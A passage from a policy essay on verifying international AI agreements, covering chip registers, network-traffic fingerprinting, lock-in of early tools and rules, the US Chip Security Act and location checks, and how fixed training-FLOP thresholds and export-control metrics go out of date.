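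The more ambitious prize would simulate a treaty. A few teams, perhaps from companies or national AI institutes, would each get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements, for example to do inference but no training. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. IFP concedes that no competition would attract attacks as strong as those of a major intelligence service. But the competition would still show which tools fail against people trying to beat them, and the consortium could repeat it with new rules as AI changed.

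The last project is a data centre whose work outsiders could verify completely, built to test whether the separate parts function together at an acceptable cost. IFP doesn't estimate its cost, though the report quotes a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a trial facility of a different kind, a data centre that would protect models from theft. Verification and protection from theft partly conflict, because some verification equipment gives attackers another way in. Of IFP's proposals, the verifiable data centre depends most on current hardware and would probably go out of date first. IFP expects to build several in turn and learn from each.

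China may not trust verification tools built by a consortium that Washington leads. IFP admits that US involvement may reduce other governments' confidence in the tools, but judges that speed is probably more important than international support. That is reasonable if the main risk is having no tools at all, but less so if rivals are slow to accept a finished device, as Andersson Sundén's account of nuclear disarmament suggests. IFP partly addresses this by recommending that US and Chinese officials use their new dialogue to discuss which technologies they would accept, and that national AI institutes, including China's, work on the techniques together.

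### Records that nobody can make later

A baseline is a record of how things stood at a given date, which inspectors can compare with what they find later. For AI it would cover how many advanced chips exist, where they are, who uses them and what for. The case for starting early is stronger for baselines than for devices, because engineers could still build a better sensor in 2030, when it would be too late to take measurements for 2027.

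Scher and Thiergart advise locating chips at a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keeping them under observation. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can train a model together and a hidden site may be hard to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a similar sequence in a US-China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate all existing ones, and then move them all into data centres that both could audit.

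The later a chip register starts, the more existing chips inspectors will be unable to find. Suppose they can never find 5% of the chips sold before the register began. Suppose also that each chip is the illustrative one from earlier, which achieves 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. If the register starts when there are 2 million chips in the world, 100,000 are missing. Those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days if they were linked efficiently, which would be difficult if they were scattered. If the register starts at 10 million chips, 500,000 are missing and could do the same in under six days. Chips missing from an early register also wear out, and they make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year.

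Current records are already incomplete. IFP reports that the United States has not done enough to stop chip smuggling into China, and it recommends that the Commerce Department use chipmakers' sales information to keep a registry. Recording only the chips' locations would not be enough, either. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If so, a registry could have correctly listed those chips in Thailand without showing who was using them.

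Records of what the chips did are harder to collect than records of where they are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that would hash the traffic on every cable carrying information in or out of a data centre. An auditor could later choose a piece of the record, demand the original data for a private check, and use the hash to tell whether the operator had supplied the right data. Without a hash taken at the time, the operator could hand over any plausible data and claim that its chips had processed it.

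Recording network traffic is probably the clearest example of option value among the tools, because auditors can decide what to look for years later. If governments learn in 2029 that some kind of training was more dangerous than anyone thought, they could look for it in traffic recorded in 2027. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to any AI data centre, whereas features inside the chips have to wait for new chips.

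The hashes would still be useless if the operator deleted the data behind them, so someone has to require operators to keep it and pay for the storage. Before an agreement, a country would also be recording its own data centres with equipment its rival had never inspected, and the rival might reasonably doubt the result. Records from that period would therefore be useful to domestic auditors but much less so to foreign ones.

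An agreement on pacing would need a different kind of baseline, because nobody can tell whether AI progress has slowed without agreeing how fast it was before. IFP suggests how much models improve over a period as one possible threshold. The current pace is already in dispute. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its independent measurements. IFP wants companies to publish more about how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI does, but advises against making this compulsory. A baseline that relies on model tests would go out of date faster than a count of chips, because a test stops measuring progress once models can answer nearly everything on it.

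### Do working tools bring agreements about?

If tools make governments more willing to negotiate, early work raises p as well as G. Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could catalyze agreements, as it has before. The scientists' network that prepared to monitor nuclear tests is a well-known possible example. But governments that want an agreement are also more likely to pay for the tools, so the tools often coming first doesn't show that they caused the agreements.

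IFP argues that with today's tools, governments that wanted reliable limits would probably need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres down. Better tools would let them restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. Without such tools, an agreement to "pace" AI development could in practice mean pausing it. If that is right, better tools would make an agreement less burdensome, and some governments that would refuse a halt might accept a narrow limit.

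The objection is that the price isn't what holds governments back. At the Berkeley workshop, according to Cankaya, even the people building the tools disagreed about how much a finished, thoroughly tested system would influence leaders. Some pointed out that the usual argument against slowing down is that rivals won't, and that verification addresses this directly. Others replied that governments currently think the benefits of racing outweigh the risks, and that verification alone would not change this. Panda and McKeon likewise expect politics to be the main obstacle.

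Scher and Thiergart's estimates give the objection some support. Because physical access can often replace missing technology, as they stress, two governments with enough political will could begin with inspectors and cameras, while better sensors won't help where there is no will. The tools should make the most difference to governments in between, which want limits but won't let a rival's inspectors near their models. Amodei argues that democracies could slow down further if they had reliable evidence about Chinese projects, which suggests that some people in the industry are in this position. Many officials in Washington seem not to be, since they could not tell Qian what lead would make them comfortable.

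Cankaya considers agreements between rivals who don't trust each other unlikely to succeed without credible verification. This is plausible, but it means only that such agreements need verification tools, not that having the tools will make them succeed.

Early tools may have more influence on the content of an agreement than on whether there is one. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification design, the rules that China and the United States negotiate will depend "to a large part" on which ones they can verify. A negotiator with a tested way to detect large training runs but none for other dangers has a strong reason to propose limiting those runs, even if experts have started to worry about something else.

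## Lock-in: how an early tool or rule becomes hard to change

If negotiators write an agreement around the tools they already have, the parties may keep using those tools after better ones exist. Lock-in is the continued use of a tool, measure or rule after people know of a better one, because changing costs too much or the parties can't agree to change. Using a worse tool for other reasons, such as not knowing of a better one, is not lock-in.

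Suppose inspectors use software that recognises training by its peaks in power use, and developers then change their methods so that the peaks disappear. The software is obsolete, but the inspectors aren't locked in if they can install something better next week. If they keep using it only because they haven't noticed the change, they are making a simple error and will stop when someone points it out.

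Lock-in comes from the costs of switching that still lie ahead, though it is easily confused with sunk cost, which is money already spent. Suppose a government has spent $50 million on network taps, and a better device would cost $10 million to install and bring $30 million more in benefits. The government should switch, because the $50 million is gone either way. An official who refuses for fear of looking wasteful is making a mistake that a successor can correct alone. But if the switch also required two years of talks with a rival, at a cost of $40 million, even an official who ignored the $50 million would keep the old taps, because switching would cost more than the added benefits.

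Error and lock-in both raise k, the model's chance that governments use tools that don't fit, but better information reduces only error.

### The economics of lock-in

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout won for reasons that had little to do with its quality. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. Training became cheaper as more people learned the same layout, and a trained typist could not easily unlearn it. Each choice was sensible, but together they made a rival layout very hard to introduce.

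*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a general model of lock-in, in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a small early lead can become permanent. Suppose tool A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more to each later one, while tool B is worth 4 to its first user and 3 more to each later one. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and later users pick A for the same reason. If everyone had chosen B instead, every user from the fifth onwards would have been better off.

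An outsider could pay new users to choose B until it caught up. With these numbers, the total payment is 9 units if nobody has chosen yet, 18 after three people have chosen A, and 126 after twenty. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse lock-in. He also found that expectations can make lock-in worse, because a buyer who expects everyone else to choose A has another reason to choose it.

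Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that harmful lock-in is much rarer than this suggests. The main evidence that August Dvorak's rival keyboard was faster came from a wartime US Navy study in which Dvorak himself was probably involved. A government study in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better product is worth more than the cost of switching, its owner can profit by arranging the switch, for example with discounts or free training. If nobody can profit, the old product may be the sensible choice. David later answered that the harm is hard to measure, because measuring it means comparing the economy with one that took a different path.

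Their reply applies well to some verification tools, since a company with a better location check could pay data centre operators to try it. But nobody owns the definition of a training run, and no company can pay Washington and Beijing to reopen a treaty. A definition in a treaty is more like a railway's track gauge, which *Path Dependence*, a survey of this literature, describes as a technique rather than a product. A gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it, but it has no seller who would gain by replacing it.

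David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides of the timing dispute can cite this problem, since advocates of building early fear that it will be too late to control AI by the time its dangers are clear, and sceptics fear the same about verification tools.

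### Four things that can be locked in

An AI agreement could get stuck with an outdated number, quantity, instrument or institution, and some of these take longer to change than others. The times below are rough judgements.

| What gets stuck | Example | Who can change it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | Months |
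| The quantity measured | Training FLOP | Lawmakers, or all parties to a treaty | One to several years |
| An instrument | A network tap or a chip feature | Operators and inspectors for a tap, chip designers for a feature | Weeks for software, months for a tap, years for a chip |
| An institution | An inspectorate with power over large training runs | Lawmakers, or all parties to a treaty | Years, sometimes decades |

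A numerical threshold is usually the easiest part of a rule to replace, if the law lets an executive body do it. The EU allows this for the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk. A threshold fixed in a treaty's main text would be much slower to change, because every party would have to agree.

Changing the quantity a rule measures is harder than changing its threshold, because companies build their reporting systems around that quantity, engineers design devices to measure it, and old records may be impossible to convert. If governments decided that inference mattered more than training, they would learn little about it from a decade of reports on training FLOP. The problem can also be hard to notice, because a government that raises its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP appears to have kept the rule up to date, although it may be measuring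 the wrong quantity.

Instruments vary most in how long they take to change. An operator can update software remotely, and a technician can replace a tap on site, but a feature etched into a chip lasts as long as the chip. These times cover only the engineering, not the time two rivals would need to accept a replacement.

A permanent institution causes harm when the law defines it by one measure, so that its staff, budget and authority would shrink if the measure were dropped. But an inspectorate with the broad powers described earlier can outlive any one instrument, so keeping it may reduce k for everything else.

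### How an early choice hardens

How hard a rule is to change depends first on its legal form. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of limits on chip exports, in January 2025. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and then revoked it. An executive rule is therefore quite easy to drop, sometimes too easy for anyone who wants stable checks. Changing a statute requires a new majority, and any party to a treaty can veto changes to it. A country that had learned to build strong models with little training compute would benefit from a treaty limit on training FLOP, so it might well refuse to replace that limit.

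Hardware adds further delay, although growth in the industry shortens it. Suppose a feature turns out to be useless and designers replace it in all new chips. If chip sales are steady and each chip lasts five years, 80% of working chips still have the old feature after one year and 40% after three. If sales double every year, at most half have it after one year and an eighth after three. The time needed to develop the new feature comes on top of this. Even a small share of old chips matters if a single unchecked site could break the agreement, since a cheat would use those chips.

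Some people also acquire an interest in keeping the tool. In June 2026 three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders to support mandatory location checks on exported chips. Sputnik's *媒體：美國公司支持法案防止人工智能芯片走私到中國* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an NBC News report, says the companies promised higher chip sales and faster export approvals, and acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop the technology. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicted that location checks would probably become the main technique under the proposed law. The companies' interest doesn't make them wrong, but once they have contracts they will have reason to resist a replacement, and so will an agency that has hired staff to run the system.

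The last step is negotiation, when officials in a hurry may settle for whatever measure is available. That will usually be one with a supplier, a budget and a record of use, rather than a better but untested one. Arthur's point about expectations applies too, since a government that expects its allies to adopt a tool will adopt it to stay compatible. Officials may know about the better tool but correctly judge that they can't get it approved in time.

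### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, shows parts of this process. It would require exported AI chips to come with some way of checking that nobody has diverted them to China or another restricted country. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling, but the checks would use some of the same technology as verifying an AI agreement.

The method that is hardest to cheat is a "ping". A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so to cheat they would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it somewhere closer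 to the server.

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that a House committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Senate then added its own version to the annual defence bill. It also added the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. By November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported growing momentum for all three, as Nvidia faced questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation over alleged smuggling.

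Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for the last half century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little, but the final text was not yet public.

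*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version from June, would allow for changing technology by letting the Commerce Department accept on-site audits, sworn statements from trusted companies, pings or other methods, and vary them by region. The department would have to keep updating the list of covered chips, and it could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness too much. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware. Because these provisions leave the choice of method fairly open, the risk of getting locked into a bad one looks modest.

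Other parts are harder to change. The first rules would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law took effect, although the final rule would not be due until a year later. The department would review the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more, and it could require improvements up to two years after each review. If it used all the time available, the first improvement might take four years. After the fifth year, the department would not have to review the mechanisms again. Improvements would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that stayed in the same data centre abroad could keep the old mechanism.

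The scheme fixes what is measured more firmly than the tool used to measure it, because all of its rules concern where chips are and who has them. The department could record the location and user of every covered chip it tracked abroad, which would help build the chip register discussed earlier. But these records would not show whether a lawful owner was training a dangerous model.

### Nvidia's objections

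Nvidia's industry association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote in March 2026 that the chip-tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track the chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

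Nvidia's public actions support him to some extent. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. The objection that verification isn't feasible is therefore weaker than it was in March, although reporting the location of cooperative customers' chips doesn't show that the tool would catch a smuggler.

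The other objection is about security. Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a control built into hardware is a permanent flaw that hackers will eventually find. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced trust in the systems that used it. Nvidia contrasts such hardware with software that customers choose to install and can control.

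This is mainly an argument against kill switches and hardware changes, which the June amendment does not direct the department to require, but it is stronger as a warning about what might come next. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before connecting. A location check would then be a step towards a control that could stop a chip from working. Having the first system would make the second easier to introduce, which advocates of control may see as an advantage and chip buyers as a threat.

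### China's reaction, and the prospects for a shared tool

China objected to location checks before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company sold in China, and demanded that it explain "backdoor" risks. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) connects the summons to the Chip Security Act, because the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The regulator also said unnamed American experts had revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies in Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied having any backdoors.

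Five days later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). This made the Chinese concern harder to dismiss, though it did not show that the H20 had a backdoor. China protested again when the Senate added the three measures to its defence bill in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

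A tool built for export enforcement could make it harder to agree on a shared one. The United States would choose the method and receive the results, and the June amendment excludes chips inside the United States, while a treaty would need checks on both countries' chips. Chinese officials who have spent years calling American tracking a backdoor would find it awkward to accept something similar, even if Chinese engineers inspected it. Chinese companies also have more reason to move to domestic chips, which would not carry the American mechanism.

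On the other hand, Beijing was suspicious of American chips before the Act and would probably remain so without it. It also has a commercial reason to criticise Nvidia, since doing so helps Chinese chipmakers. Many proposed checks, such as network taps, don't depend on trusting the chip, so the damage would most likely be to methods inside it, such as confidential computing, which Nvidia's location software uses. There is little evidence of a lasting effect, because Beijing has objected to American trade measures and unilateral tracking, and nobody has yet offered it a jointly designed alternative.

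The US government could reduce the damage by keeping export checks technically separate from any tool it wants to share. That would cost more, and officials who already had a working system would be tempted to reuse it.

### Doing nothing also locks something in

A government that builds no tools also loses options. Companies keep filling data centres with chips that lack the features inspectors want, and the buildings' layout may make trusted meters awkward to add later. Operators who have never admitted an inspector will treat the first inspection as a new burden and lobby against it. If sales double annually, as in the earlier example, each year of delay doubles the number of chips that cannot be checked, although these chips later shrink as a share of the total, just as chips with a bad feature would.

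Which of the two kinds of lock-in is worse depends on the tool. In the numerical example of tools A and B, introducing the better tool is much easier while nobody is using either than after twenty users have chosen the worse one. For a chip feature or a treaty's unit of measurement, a few years without a rule may therefore do less harm than a bad rule with established users. Waiting is harder to justify for baselines, because nobody can make them later.

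Companies can also deploy their own tools while governments wait. Nvidia's tool was running on more than 100,000 chips before Congress passed the Act, and Nvidia designed it for its own customers and American audits. If the two governments want a check in 2029 and nobody has built a shared one, their negotiators may have to start from Nvidia's tool.

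## Fixed FLOP thresholds: how a measure goes out of date

Most of the limits on AI that governments have put into law, or that researchers have drafted for treaties, are based on the number of FLOP used in training. Regulators adopted this measure in 2023 and 2024, and AI has changed a good deal since, so its history is the best available evidence of how quickly a measure goes out of date and how readily governments update it.

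### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators wanted to find models that might cause large-scale harm before companies released them, and if possible before companies built them. They couldn't start with testing, because nobody can test a model before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the advantages of using compute instead. A developer can estimate the compute from the model's design and the amount of data, and would do so anyway to plan the budget. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or the data. With a given set of methods, a developer can't cut the compute much without making the model worse. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, and for 10^26 at about $70 million.

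Training compute is only indirectly connected to danger. More compute lowers a model's error in predicting data, which tends to bring more abilities, and a more able model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler consider compute a very crude proxy for risk because each of these links is imperfect. Abilities can also appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

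Both papers therefore recommend using the threshold only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine which precautions the company must take. EU law already takes a similar approach to large websites, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

### The thresholds in law and in draft treaties

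| Rule | Line in training FLOP | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and manages its risks | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, with a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties for the developer | Vetoed |
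| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | Draft |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | Ban | Draft |

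The American order's threshold was meant to cover future models, and no developer had officially reported a run above 10^26 operations by July 2024. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and several runs had already exceeded it. A company whose model is above the EU threshold can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the number of users. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

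A second, lower EU threshold gets less attention. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, explains that a model must reach 10^23 FLOP to count as general-purpose. It also cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which anyone can download.

Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower limits than national laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists one at 10^24 FLOP and another, from the campaign group PauseAI, at 10^25. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban new training runs above 10^24, about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they say nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

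*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a fast procedure for revising the limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could reverse a lowered limit by blocking approval.

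### The ageing in numbers

Developers keep finding better designs and training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the line that catches the same ability after t years is

line after t years = original line ÷ g^t

If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to fall by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 4.1 × 10^22 after five years. If the factor is 6, it will be about 1.3 × 10^21.

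Estimates of g vary widely. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that gains for language models are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Line after one year | Line after five years | Time until the need has fallen 100-fold |
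|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1.1 years |

The rate in the last row can't last for five years, because it would bring the total down to 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can perform in about 13 seconds. Part of the spread in rates probably arises because, as Heim and Koessler note, researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or at what stage of a model's life to take it. Even the difference between annual rates of 3 and 6 grows to a factor of 32 after five years, so a legislature that wrote a schedule of falling limits into law would be guessing how fast they should fall.

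The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the threshold would have to drop to about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026 to catch the same ability. If it falls by a factor of 6, the threshold would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^23, almost the level below which the EU doesn't consider a model general-purpose.

MIRI's draft bans training runs at 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to report them from 10^22. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, then after 4.2 years a developer could reach the ability that now takes 10^24 FLOP with a run that needs no report. At 6 times a year, it would take 2.6 years. The draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, enough for a 10^22 FLOP run in about a week. Barnett, one of the drafters, accepts that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single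 consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, though its compute limits might slow that research anyway. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers need compute to test new ideas, and that developing some innovations requires training large models. If a treaty cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3 times to 1.5, then after five years it would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to match what 10^24 achieves now, instead of 4.1 × 10^21. But researchers would still find ideas that need only small experiments, and verifying limits on research is harder than counting chips.

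These figures show how far a threshold might have to fall, but Heim and Koessler argue that the right adjustment could be smaller. A given ability may become less dangerous because defenders use AI too, or because institutions get better at handling attacks.

### A line that is too high and too low

The same threshold can also come to cover too many models. Training runs for leading models have grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest would be about 1,000 times bigger in five years, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would be ordinary. Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $7 million to about $1.3 million after five years. More and more small companies would then face duties meant for the leading developers.

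Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains makes this worse. At the same prices, a run of 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $29,000 today and $5,500 in five years. A regulator who lowered the threshold this way would eventually supervise almost every university department that trains models.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines the models of concern as those that match or exceed the most advanced, so the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. But the Commission must also take account of better algorithms under the Act, which usually means lowering the threshold. Under a treaty meant to keep every model below a fixed level of ability, the threshold would only ever fall, unless experience showed that level to be safer than the drafters had thought. If officials don't agree on the purpose first, they can argue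 about the number indefinitely, and leaving it unchanged may be easiest.

### What the count misses

The calculation above assumes that ability comes mostly from one large training run, called pre-training. Developers then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much. They knew that improvements after pre-training could raise ability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but expected these to add to the gains from larger runs, not replace them.

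The assumption that more training compute means a more capable model looked weaker in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the case shows that ranking models by compute can fail, not that compute has stopped mattering.

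Lawmakers can partly close this gap by changing what they count. The EU and California count later training, and MIRI's draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including large searches over training settings.

Inference is harder to include. A model can often do better if it works longer on a problem, or if it produces many answers and a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy inference as one of four ways to get leading capabilities from a training run below the threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may need so many chips that they are feasible only at monitored sites. That helps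 a treaty that tracks chips, but not a law that depends on developers reporting their training runs.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce similar abilities with much less compute. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and another distilled it with 5 × 10^23, the EU's threshold would cover the first model but not the second.

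AI systems could advance AI research without any single run reaching the threshold. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, and that a model able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. Suppose 10,000 chips run 1,250 copies of a model, at eight chips each. The copies could design 1,000 experiments of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, to be run on a few more chips. None would reach the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires a report, but together they would use 9 × 10^24, nine times the amount the draft bans in a single run. The draft's rule on large searches would cover some of this, but a thousand loosely related experiments might not count as one search. Successful experiments would also make the threshold go out of date faster.

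### Export controls: repeated repairs to a number

The US government has had to revise another compute measure several times since 2022. In October of that year it restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of the links between chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with links slow enough to fall outside the rule. They were nearly as fast as the originals at most AI calculations.

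A year later the Commerce Department dropped the limit on link speed and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, and on TPP relative to chip area. One of the new limits was a TPP of 2,400. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368.

The other gap was in what the rule covered. The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers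 of advanced AI chips.

BIS (2026) released a rule to close this gap in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The count includes linked data centres that share work, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cites TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s.

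At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Chips running at 40% of that speed would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 39 days, and the EU's 10^25 in a little over a year. A Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP and still train a model that the draft treaty would ban. Unlike training FLOP, the new measure counts capacity, so it also covers inference. Better algorithms will still make it less effective, since the same 750 chips will produce stronger models each year.

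This record shows some lock-in and some quick repair. The change to the chip limits took one year, because a single department could rewrite its own rule, whereas any party to a treaty could veto a change. Renting access to chips stayed outside the rules for three years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and later supported a bill to give it authority over such services. The law firm also sees signs that government agencies disagreed over whether to issue the new rule. The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 and went about eighteen months without replacing it.

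This fits the definition of lock-in only loosely. Officials knew about the problem and took a long time to agree on a remedy, but the part that was slow to change was the rule's scope. They kept TPP as the unit and applied it to whole data centres instead of single chips. BIS also claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If courts accept that claim, the fix would apply retroactively, at some cost to businesses that relied on the earlier advice.

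### The defence of FLOP

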